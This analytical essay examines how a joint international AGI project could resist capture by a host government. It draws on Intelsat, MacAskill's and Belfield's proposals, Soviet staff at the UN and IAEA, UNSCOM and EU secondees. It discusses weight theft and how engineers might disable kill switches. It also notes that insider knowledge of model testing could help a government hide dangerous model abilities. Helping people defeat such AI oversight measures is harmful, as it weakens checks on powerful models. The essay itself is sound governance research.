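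After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, and it monitored staff for unusual behaviour. These precautions work regardless of nationality. The two-person rule might work even better in a joint project, because two people who answer to different governments are less likely to collude for either one. Theft does not always involve staff. Once a model is available online, outsiders can train a smaller one to imitate its answers, and OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model.

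A national project may protect its owner's secrets better, but it would leave every other state facing a single government in sole control of the technology, which a joint project is meant to prevent. A rival with no share in the work would have the strongest reason to steal it. If the agreement entitled every partner to a copy of the weights, an employee who took them home would give her government nothing new, though she might make it easier for an outsider to steal them. The theft argument is therefore strongest against a project that includes rivals but withholds the weights from them, and much weaker against one among close allies who share the results.

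Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require reading the full weights of a frontier model, and that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This makes theft easier to prevent in a joint project, since most of its foreign staff would never need that access. But if the host fills those small groups with its own citizens for security, no foreign employee could see if the host copied the weights for its own use.

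## The view that control lies with whoever holds the machines and the votes

Unlike the first two views, a third view holds that it matters little where the staff come from, because control of a joint body depends on who owns the machines, whose territory they stand on and how many votes each member has. A foreign engineer can object to a takeover, but the host country can cancel her site pass. The main historical example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

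### Intelsat and its American manager

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in satellites to build a network alone. It brought in other countries largely to win goodwill in its contest with the Soviet Union, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own the network jointly. COMSAT managed it for the first 15 years.

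Votes depended on use of the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, partly because long-distance domestic calls counted, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many members joined later, so it always had a veto. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For a few subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead without any European support if Canada, Japan and Australia all backed it.

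In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. The allies gained more later, because the interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. Those terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence this way, and accepted it in return for a quick start and control over the early choices, such as the type of satellite.

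Foreign staff can have contributed little to these gains, since an American company was running the network when the allies won them. The allies got them by negotiating, and could rely on a written promise. Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, so they did not need an employee to bring the knowledge home.

Votes were probably not the whole explanation either. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and Intelsat's members had the right to own and operate their own stations. If the United States had taken the satellites for itself, its partners could have refused to connect to them. The United States could run a finished AI model without any such partner. Forethought argues that allies would still have a strong bargaining position in AI, because Taiwan and the Netherlands supply parts of the chip industry that nobody can currently replace, but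 concedes that this could change once the United States owned enough chips. Allies might then lose their leverage over an AI project at about the time the model was ready, whereas their leverage over Intelsat lasted as long as the network did.

### MacAskill's plan

The philosopher William MacAskill turned this history into a design for a joint AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't plan to pursue. He says he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics, but he includes them because political leaders might one day set up such a project in a hurry. The core idea, as given in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries should have real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

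MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. He leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

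A country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had stopped training frontier models themselves and had not attacked members. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy shares but would get no votes.

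Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These would include what values and limits to build into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision, without the founders' separate consent. If companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to it lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to take every major decision by itself. It could even decide alone on the rule against an AI loyal to one country, which the draft gives as an example of a major decision. The clause on founders' consent therefore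 protects the allies far more than the two-thirds vote does.

The project would hire one or more companies to build the models, as Intelsat hired companies to build satellites. MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so an American company or its subsidiary would employ many of the people doing the work. Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research and development anywhere else. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founders' territory.

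Two technical safeguards would back up these rules. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill says both measures are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

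He proposes no rule on the nationality of staff. In his plan, nationality matters mainly in the bargaining before the project is set up. Allies could threaten to ban their citizens from working on AI projects in the United States, and foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the United States would not end up wholly dominant.

### A project without the allies' votes, and one without the United States

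In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the sites, networks and personnel. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could object ("voice") and, if that failed, withdraw ("exit"). His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who contributed money and got limited access to the technology.

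Belfield thinks this would still restrain the United States, because a government that has to keep its partners' support must show them evidence and would find it hard to start a training run in secret. That seems plausible while the project needs the partners' money and chips. But he also notes that many secure government facilities employ only citizens, sometimes only people born in the country. If the agencies in charge applied such rules strictly, the partners would have few of their own people inside to tell them whether the evidence was complete.

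The opposite approach is to leave out the strongest states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and resources but too little of either to compete alone. The United States and China would not take part. The partners would pool computing, data and researchers at a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and use as little computing in non-member states as possible. The reasoning resembles the case for Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system.

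Abecassis and colleagues worry mainly about dependence on outsiders. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have its data copied. The *Blueprint* leaves most of the internal rules to the founders, and offers no voting formula and no safeguard against a host that seizes a core facility. It calls for quick decisions and considerable freedom for the project's leaders. That would make sense in a fast-moving field, but it would also give a member more to gain by winning over those leaders.

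The *Blueprint* also treats national loyalty as an advantage. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people from those other countries who now work for American companies. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of the 87 to work "in the service of their homelands and of humanity". A researcher who gives up an American salary for that reason may be a devoted employee, but she may also find it harder than most to refuse a request from her homeland.

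### If the host orders its citizens to seize the site

Suppose a project has just finished a model much better than any other, and the host government orders its own citizens on the staff to lock out their foreign colleagues and keep the machines running.

Belfield's partnership would offer almost no resistance to capture by the United States, because American agencies would already control the site. Much of what the partners feared might not count as capture, since they would have agreed to let Washington decide. Their right to leave would be worth most before the cluster was complete and least after the model was finished. They would be better off if the project had already given them copies of the weights. Belfield suggests that licensed companies or agencies in each participating country might hold copies, though he presents this mainly as a way to run the model more efficiently. With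 those copies, the partners would keep the current model, but the United States could train the next one without them.

MacAskill's plan would do better. Washington would need five other founders to decrypt the stored weights, while the other eight could decrypt them without Washington and run the model on their half of the data centres. This is close to the balance the 1946 plan sought by spreading nuclear plants among nations.

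The balance is weaker than it looks, though. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever seized a working data centre might also get a usable copy of the model. Half of the project's computing is also much less than half of the world's. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of global AI computing capacity. Much of that would presumably remain in private American data centres, which the government could requisition once it had the model.

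The kill switches would therefore have to work. MacAskill doesn't say how many leaders would have to agree to use them. If one is enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and so could anyone who hacked or threatened New Zealand. If several must agree, they might take too long. Engineers with physical control of a site might disconnect the switch or replace the parts that respond to it. A switch that stopped the machines whenever it lost contact with the other founders would be harder to defeat, but a network fault could interrupt months of training.

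Somebody also has to install the switches, check that they still work and make sure that the host has not copied the weights beforehand. If only American employees of an American contractor did this at the American sites, the other founders would be relying on people whom the US government could order to disable the safeguards. A handful of foreign engineers with a right to inspect this equipment would protect the allies better than hundreds of foreigners elsewhere in the project. The third view is right that staff with no keys and no votes cannot stop a determined host, but the nationality of the few people who look after the keys still matters a great deal. MacAskill's plan needs something from the first view on this point.

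A host would probably gain less from a seizure under the *Blueprint*. If France, for example, seized a core facility on its soil, other members would still have their own facilities, and France has no large reserve of private computing to add to what it seized. It would also depend on its neighbours for trade and on American companies for new chips. This protection comes mostly from choosing members of roughly similar strength. It would not require anyone to invent a reliable kill switch, but the partners would still need to keep copies of the model in more than one country. The US government could also still restrict the partnership's chip supply, however the partners arranged their staff, votes and sites.

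### What governments have agreed to

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted MacAskill's plan or Belfield's. The closest effort to the *Blueprint* is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a statement from the French president's office, describes it as a way to pool public computing and private investment.

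Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* gives the fullest account of the project's structure. The states plan to form a consortium that will pool their computing capacity and hold the shares in a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing among them. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. One partner is AMD, an American chip company, so even this project depends on an American supplier from the start.

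Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory aims to work on frontier models and is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The public computing would be modest for that purpose. The seven states are considering 100 million graphics-processor hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, the laboratory will look beyond today's large language models to models of the physical world and new methods of machine learning.

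Libnanews reports that the founders have not yet announced which sites will supply the computing, how much each state will contribute or on what terms the laboratory will publish its models. Those choices will largely determine whether there is anything to capture. If the laboratory publishes its model weights, a host that seized a site would gain only the hardware. If the states reserve time on public machines they already run, each could withdraw its own share but would not control the others' shares.

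Other agreements in 2026 dealt with oversight or standards and did not set up joint development. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China backs as a forum for governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Britain and Canada agreed in October to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Canada is also investing $1.6 billion in a Canadian developer, Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

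The United States has meanwhile sought one of the things MacAskill thought might draw it into a joint project, a secure supply of chips and equipment from allies. In November it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and Germany and the Netherlands were expected to follow (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). With those two, seven of MacAskill's nine founders would have signed. The declaration provides for working groups on supply chains and security, and the United States secured it without having to offer its partners a share in building frontier models.

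## Whether staff take instructions from home: Soviet-bloc nationals at the UN and the IAEA

Every Soviet citizen on the UN staff pledged to take no instructions from any government, but nearly all of them seem to have kept taking instructions from Moscow. The fullest account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). US intelligence agencies prepared it for the committee, so it is an adversary's account, and it rarely names its sources. It estimates that about 800 Soviets worked for the UN and its agencies. Its table for 1984 lists 773, including 469 at the UN itself and 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

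### How Moscow ran its nationals

The Soviet state and the Communist Party controlled which citizens could apply for UN jobs. The Foreign Ministry in Moscow kept track of expected vacancies and collected candidates from other ministries, some of which had come to regard particular UN posts as their own. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, investigated each candidate's background and also put forward its own officers, with invented careers. The party's Central Committee then had to approve every name, and the nomination for the most senior post, an Under-Secretary-General, went to the Politburo, the party's ruling body. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the KGB even controlled the UN's information office in Moscow, which handled the application forms. The UN took on the chosen candidate on secondment, with a short contract.

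On arrival in New York, Geneva or Vienna, a Soviet staff member reported to the Soviet mission, his country's delegation to the organisation, before he reported to his UN office. The mission gave him instructions, supervised his work and evaluated him for the Soviet personnel system. He also wrote an annual report estimating the value of his UN post to the Soviet Union. The Foreign Ministry used these reports to plan which posts to fill in future.

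He also belonged to a party group. Its secretary passed on the Central Committee's decisions and made sure that members used their UN jobs to support current propaganda campaigns. The mission's security officer, who worked for the KGB, used informants to watch all the Soviets in the mission and the Secretariat. Staff had to report every contact with a foreigner, including ordinary work meetings. They avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's restaurants and coffee shops, because if they were seen they would have to write a report. Newell wrote in the Boston Globe in February 1985 that Soviet staff in New York lived in a Soviet housing compound and went to work in chartered buses.

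Each employee handed his entire UN salary to a finance clerk at the mission, who gave him back what a diplomat of the same rank earned there, plus 10%. When he left the UN, he also had to surrender what he had paid into its pension fund. The US agencies estimated that Moscow made about $20 million a year from these kickbacks, which works out to roughly $25,000 per employee. Other member states' contributions covered 90% of the salaries. The practice apparently began out of jealousy, after the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained in the early 1960s that recent graduates in international organisations were earning three times his salary and buying Western cars.

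Whatever its origin, the system removed the protection that international pay and pensions are supposed to give. A Soviet translator in Geneva had a UN contract, but the Soviet mission controlled his income, his next job and often his housing. This is close to the most extreme case of Hammarskjöld's argument about what a secondee stands to lose.

### Shevchenko's account and the UN's replies

Arkady Shevchenko was the most senior Soviet official at the UN from 1973 until he defected to the United States in April 1978. His memoir, *Breaking with Moscow*, appeared a few months before the Senate report and agrees with most of it. He wrote that every Soviet national who took the UN's oath "must commit perjury", having already promised to use the job in Soviet interests (quoted in The New York Review of Books). *Spying at the U.N.*, a New York Times article (Sciolino, 1985), reports that he also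 described attending morning briefings at the Soviet mission, where he received explicit instructions on how to do his UN work.

Shevchenko had a personal stake in his account. He had spied for the CIA for two and a half years before he defected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Book Tells How Ex-Gromyko Aide Helped Break Secret Codes*, and he depended on American protection afterwards. For this reason the reviewer in The New York Review of Books, a former Irish delegate to the UN, began the memoir with considerable suspicion, but came to think it probably reasonably truthful. The memoir's agreement with the Senate report is weaker confirmation than it looks, because American intelligence officers had questioned Shevchenko at length and the two sources are therefore not independent.

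Better confirmation comes from people with no reason to help Washington. Senior UN officials admitted to Newell that they routinely "freeze out" Soviet colleagues when important matters come up, and one said that people told those colleagues only what they wanted to reach Moscow. The Soviet government was also open about its view of international officials, as Khrushchev's proposal for an office headed by three people had shown.

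The number of spies is much less certain. The US agencies judged that about a quarter of the Soviet staff were intelligence officers, that the KGB and the military intelligence service had recruited many more as helpers, and that all of them had to answer KGB requests. Newell reported an American estimate of a third. Shevchenko said half, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief, but he counted anyone with an assigned intelligence task as well as the professional officers. Figures for the total number of Soviet staff differed too. When Senator William Roth announced that 200 of the 800 were spies, a UN spokesman replied that the organisation had employed only 427 Soviets the previous September. He accepted that Roth's total might be right if it included related agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say*.

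Outsiders could not check any of these proportions, but some of the spying came to light in court. In May 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the Secretariat in New Jersey as they collected microfilm of American anti-submarine secrets from an orange juice carton. Their supposed agent in the US Navy was working for the FBI. The two men had no diplomatic immunity, and US authorities successfully prosecuted them, according to The Cipher Brief.

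Brian Urquhart, a British Under-Secretary-General and the UN's longest-serving official, told Sciolino that the international civil service was a good idea that worked "to a surprisingly large extent". He said people don't throw out the Bible's precepts because not everyone lives up to them. This is a reasonable defence of the staff as a whole, since by our arithmetic only about 7% of the Secretariat's 6,000 or so employees were Soviet. But it would not reassure a government whose security depended on a particular post held by a Soviet secondee.

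### What Moscow gained

The control system gave Moscow early warning of UN plans. The mission reviewed each employee's UN work, so Soviet diplomats heard about recommendations while the Secretariat was still drafting them, when they were easiest to change. The KGB could read some of the UN's coded cables. Soviet conference staff gave their diplomats advance copies of speeches that delegates had supplied for the interpreters. The Soviet Under-Secretary-General was much less discreet. During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, he passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate, and other delegates complained.

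Soviet staff also shaped documents. A Secretariat paper for a 1983 UN trade conference in Belgrade compared Soviet aid so favourably with Western aid that the United States protested. The CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984) cites the same paper and claims that a Soviet official sidetracked an investigation into "yellow rain", an alleged toxin weapon in Southeast Asia. Many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings, so there may have been little evidence of a weapon to hide.

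In July 1984 Viktor Andreev, a Soviet official, took charge of the UN Secretariat's news digest for senior staff. A New York tabloid called him the Kremlin's master spy. In the Washington Times article *'Master Spy' Gives Newsletter at U.N. a New Slant on Events*, Constantine (1985) reported a more modest finding about one issue from March 1985. None of its six items criticized the Soviet Union, and it omitted the American vice-president's visit to a refugee camp in Sudan.

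A single issue of the digest is thin evidence, and many editors would have left out the refugee camp. But an editor can slant a digest without writing anything false, and readers will notice only if they check the original reports. The council of a joint AI project would probably rely on summaries of model tests in much the same way. It could guard against slanted summaries by giving every delegation the full results, or by having people from two rival states write each summary together.

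The Soviets also used UN posts to collect technology. From the late 1950s they took jobs in the IAEA's libraries and research offices, which gave them legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases. Elsewhere in the UN they photocopied technical literature on UN machines and shipped boxes of it home at the UN's expense. They also tried to get the UN's industrial development body to buy advanced computers for projects in Soviet-friendly countries, which would have bypassed Western export controls. Their choice of posts was consistent with this aim, since the CIA counted 67 Soviets at the IAEA in 1984 but only six at the UN Development Programme, one of the UN's main aid agencies.

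Much of this material was not secret, because any staff member could read it in the library. The UN's laxity saved Moscow trouble and money, but it probably exposed few secrets that a member state had tried to protect. One Scandinavian ambassador told Newell that he struggled to see the value of what could be learned in such a transparent organisation.

### Why control of the staff did not bring command of the UN

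The great powers agreed in 1946 that a Soviet national should head the department that served the Security Council. Soviets held the post from then on, and by the mid-1980s 15 Soviet nationals worked in the department. But other members had created alternative groups of staff to bypass it, and the CIA judged Soviet influence on the Council through the department to be "effectively neutralized". Its analysts based this judgement on academic studies and warned that most of the systematic ones were nearly 20 years old. However, the officials who spoke of freezing out their Soviet colleagues gave a similar account in 1985.

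The UN could work around the department because other people could do its job, but members were still paying for a department that many of them avoided. A Soviet official who wanted to serve the UN honestly would also have been excluded along with the rest. A joint AI project could not bypass a suspect group so easily if that group held the only copy of the weights or included the only people who understood the training software.

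Soviet staff controlled some local offices. Gely Dneprovsky, who became head of personnel at the UN's Geneva office in 1978, hired Soviets and their allies on temporary contracts, which did not need approval from UN headquarters in New York. These staff could then apply for permanent posts as internal candidates. Also in 1978, 500 schoolchildren held a mock General Assembly in the UN's Geneva building and voted to remove two of the Soviet Union's three seats. The next morning they found the doors locked. The Soviet official in charge of conference services had them locked without consulting the building's director, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

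These officials could bully schoolchildren and fill vacancies, but they could not pass resolutions or set the budget. American protests and UN officials sometimes stopped them. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, blocked some Soviet appointments, though he needed Soviet support for his diplomacy and had to choose which disputes to pursue. Moscow's supervision also failed in the most important post, since Shevchenko was working for the CIA while he headed the department for the Security Council and attended the mission's briefings.

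The United States also used its powers as host. Congress extended the travel restrictions on Soviet-bloc diplomats to Secretariat officials from the same countries, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*. A UN legal officer had already said that such restrictions would violate a 1947 agreement. In March 1986 Washington ordered the Soviet, Ukrainian and Byelorussian missions to cut their combined staff to 170 by April 1988. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1986) records the UN Legal Counsel's opinion that the host could not set a mission's size without consultation. In September the United States nevertheless demanded that 25 members of the Soviet mission leave.

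That dispute concerned delegates, but the travel rules applied to UN employees. A host that doubts the loyalty of its partners' nationals has a motive to restrict them, and its police can enforce the restrictions. In a joint AI project, restrictions that began as sensible precautions against spying could gradually remove the people who were supposed to notice if the host took over.

### When a secondee refuses to go home

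A secondee who breaks with his government may also lose his place in the joint body. According to *Shevchenko row threatens to involve U.N. Secretariat*, a 1978 newspaper report, Shevchenko hoped to keep his UN post after he ignored instructions to fly to Moscow. He soon left the post. Vladimir Yakimetz, who had joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977, went to court over whether he could stay at the UN.

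By 1983 Yakimetz was a programme officer on a one-year extension, and his letter of appointment described him as seconded from the Soviet government. On 8 February a superior told him of plans to request another extension for him. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February and resigned from Soviet service on 10 February. The UN let him work until his contract expired in December and then refused to renew it.

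Emilio Olivares, a senior aide to Pérez de Cuéllar, said of Yakimetz's employment, "We didn't extend it because we can't." He explained that Soviet consent was essential and that the Soviets had refused. *U.N. Chief Rejects Soviet Defector's Job Plea* (Bernstein, 1984) reported that Olivares thought a return would be politically difficult if Moscow opposed it, even after Yakimetz became an American citizen.

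Yakimetz relied on a 1982 General Assembly resolution that promised fixed-term staff "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment after five years of good service. He argued that the Secretary-General could not have given him such consideration while believing that Moscow had to agree. Before the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes, the Secretary-General took a different position from his aide. He accepted that no legal obstacle existed and said he had considered the case and decided against Yakimetz in the organisation's interests.

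The tribunal ruled for the UN in June 1984. The UN needed the consent of the government concerned to renew a secondment, but the Secretary-General could have offered Yakimetz a new career appointment. The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment and let it stand in May 1987. It found unanimously that the tribunal had addressed whether there was a legal obstacle to employing him further, and by 11 votes to 3 that the tribunal had not misread the UN Charter. According to a United Nations summary (1987), the tribunal had accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had considered the case, without requiring him to show when or how. The Court did not regard this as a breach of the Charter, because the rules set no procedure. For Judge Schwebel, the essential issue was whether Yakimetz had received reasonable consideration (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*).

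A secondee could therefore stay on if the head of the organisation agreed, but the head had good reason to refuse when the secondee's government was powerful. In 1990 the tribunal ruled in favour of three Chinese translators who wanted to stay against their government's wishes, because the UN had no valid secondment agreement for them. They later received career appointments. The difference seems to have been the paperwork, which is a poor basis for asking anyone to defy a government. A joint AI project that wanted secondees to refuse improper orders would have to promise beforehand to keep employing those who did.

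### Western governments and their own nationals

The United States screened its own nationals for UN jobs while complaining that Moscow did the same. President Truman's Executive Order 10422, issued in January 1953, provided for loyalty investigations of Americans who worked at the UN or applied to. Hammarskjöld had to deal with these investigations that year, and they became a standing programme. The findings went to the Secretary-General, who formally made his own decision. Hammarskjöld's predecessor, Trygve Lie, had dismissed American staff before the order was issued because they refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. The Administrative Tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of them, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay. The checks continued until 1986, when a federal court found them unconstitutional.

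The American programme mainly controlled which Americans the UN hired. It did not let the US mission supervise them daily or take their salaries. But a government can make its nationals cautious without instructing them. An American who needed clearance from Washington to get a UN job had a reason to avoid unpopular opinions, and one who already had a job would have remembered the dismissals.

Some Western states also paid their nationals, which UN rules forbade. More than 70 countries had civil servants on loan to the UN in 1984, and Sciolino reported that West Germany and Japan topped up the salaries of theirs, arguing that New York was expensive. The United States made up any financial loss when its officials returned to government service. Sciolino found no evidence that the subsidised employees went on serving their governments. But one Western ambassador told her that he expected his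 nationals on the staff to report to him on what was happening at the UN, and called this "perfectly natural".

The CIA's use of Shevchenko deserves the same scrutiny as the KGB's use of his subordinates. When Shevchenko passed on what he learned in his work, he betrayed Moscow, but he also broke the UN's ban on taking outside instructions by acting on behalf of the host country.

### The inspectors in Iraq

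A more serious Western case concerned the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them. They also gave it intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it. From the mid-1990s, with help from several governments, the commission intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons.

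UNSCOM's leaders knew about that work. But in March 1999 the Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that the United States had also placed agents and eavesdropping equipment within the inspection effort for three years, without telling UNSCOM's leaders, to listen to Iraq's military. The equipment used the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. If this account is right, one member secretly used the body's access to Iraq for its own purposes, which comes closer to capture than anything the Soviets achieved with their larger numbers in New York.

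Washington could do this without party groups or salary kickbacks because UNSCOM depended on American technology that it could not easily replace or inspect. A few technicians could exploit that dependence, and inspectors of other nationalities might have worked beside the equipment for years without noticing. Foreign staff in a joint AI project would face the same difficulty if one member supplied the monitoring system and nobody else understood it well enough to inspect it.

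Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made its accusations easier to believe. It had expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997. The commission then withdrew most of the others, and the inspectors returned only after Russia mediated. After American and British air strikes in December 1998, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back. A year later, the Security Council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff were to be international civil servants bound by Article 100 of the Charter. This addressed the secondees' loyalty, but the new commission still needed intelligence from governments.

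### Nationality and inspection at the IAEA

The 69 Soviets at the IAEA included one of its deputy directors general, Boris Semenov. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accused Soviet staff of monitoring foreign nuclear programmes and trying to acquire technology, but not of spoiling inspections. It noted that the Soviet Union and the West shared an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Staff who follow orders from home do a joint body little harm when their government wants the body to succeed.

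At the IAEA, inspected states often treated inspectors as representatives of their home countries. The agency's standard safeguards agreement requires it to propose each inspector to the state concerned, which can object. The Director General may take repeated refusals to the agency's governing board if they impede inspections, but proposing somebody else is usually easier. Roger Richter, an American who had worked as an IAEA inspector, told a Senate committee in 1981 that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out the inspections in Iraq since 1976. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, who diplomats said were French and German. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, objected strongly.

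A state may legitimately fear that an inspector from a rival country will take its industrial secrets home. But if it can reject individual inspectors, it can also exclude the most capable ones, or accept only those from countries unlikely to press it. Few countries have experts in uranium enrichment, so refusing two or three nationalities can seriously weaken inspections. Even if the inspectorate as a whole includes many nationalities, the inspectors who visit a particular plant may come from only a few.

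Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist in the programme who later defected, wrote in 1998 that Iraqis who had worked at the IAEA, one of them as an inspector, helped Iraq understand the agency's methods and avoid detection. Hamza is a doubtful witness, since some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved false, but this claim is plausible because an inspector could hardly avoid learning what his colleagues looked for and where they did not go. He could have passed this on after returning home, without stealing a document or taking orders from Baghdad while he worked in Vienna. Someone who had helped a joint AI project test models for dangerous abilities could be just as useful to a government that wanted to hide such abilities in its own model.

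## Whether staff favour their own countries without being told to

Most governments have never directed their nationals the way Moscow did, but an official who gets no instructions may still favour her own country. Suppose a Japanese engineer in a joint body recommends a Japanese supplier. Her ministry may have asked her to, or she may have guessed that it would be pleased. She may prefer Japanese ways of working because she trained in them. Or she may know better than her colleagues which Japanese companies are reliable.

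An official whose recommendation favours her own country may be following its instructions, sharing its outlook or using local knowledge. Her colleagues would see the same recommendation in each case, but each needs a different response. A secure job and pension would help her resist instructions. They would not correct a shared outlook, because she would already be following her own judgement. People with other backgrounds would have to review her choices. If she is using local knowledge, the joint body benefits and should mostly leave her alone.

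### Secondees at the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has about a thousand officials on secondment, mostly from national administrations. They are a hard test of independence because their home employers still pay their salaries and usually expect them back. Yet Trondal, Murdoch and Geys conclude in *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (2015) that these secondees are relatively independent of their governments.

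The three researchers describe their method in a shorter article, *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015). In early 2011 they sent a web survey to all 1,098 secondees then at the Commission, and about 400 took part. They asked secondees how far they represented the Commission in their daily work and how far they represented their own government, then subtracted one score from the other. They did the same for whose interests secondees emphasised when making a proposal. The secondees generally leaned towards the Commission.

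The researchers also looked for a "revolving door" effect, their name for what Hammarskjöld feared in secondees who expect to return home, and found only weak support for it. Equal treatment mattered more, since secondees who felt that the Commission treated them like permanent staff behaved more like permanent staff. That is encouraging, because a joint body can treat people equally without much difficulty. But the causation might be reversed, since people who already identify with the Commission may be slower to feel slighted.

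A more serious weakness is that the secondees were describing themselves. A Soviet translator at the UN in New York would presumably also have claimed to be loyal to the UN. Nearly two thirds of the Commission's secondees are missing from the sample, and any who were working mainly for their home government had good reason to ignore the survey or give the expected answers. The questions also can't distinguish secondees who emphasise their country's interests because their ministry told them to from those who simply think their country is right.

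Murdoch, Trondal and Geys come closer to isolating a shared outlook in *Representative bureaucracy*. They found that secondees from countries that prefer national to European powers were more likely to see themselves as representing their own governments. But those governments may also keep in closer touch with their secondees, so instructions could still partly explain the result.

### Whether long service changes people

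Joint bodies often hope their staff will gradually adopt the institution's norms by working there, a process called socialisation. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, tested for this among the Commission's most senior permanent officials. A little under half of the people she approached responded, giving 198 responses across surveys from 1996 and 2002. She scored their support for a stronger EU on a scale from one to seven.

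After allowing for officials' backgrounds, Hooghe found that each extra year of service went with a rise in support of only 0.014 points, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, a neutral official would take 71 years to become a mild supporter. Among the 78 officials who had joined before turning 30, the same change would take about 13 years.

Where officials came from mattered more than how long they had served. Other things being equal, officials from the least federal countries scored about 3.8 and those from the most federal about 5.7. Germans and Belgians grow up with power divided between levels of government, so adding a European level may seem natural to them. This is good evidence that officials from the same country share an outlook without being instructed by their government. But it isn't evidence of favouritism, because a German official who wants a stronger EU may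 not be favouring Germany.

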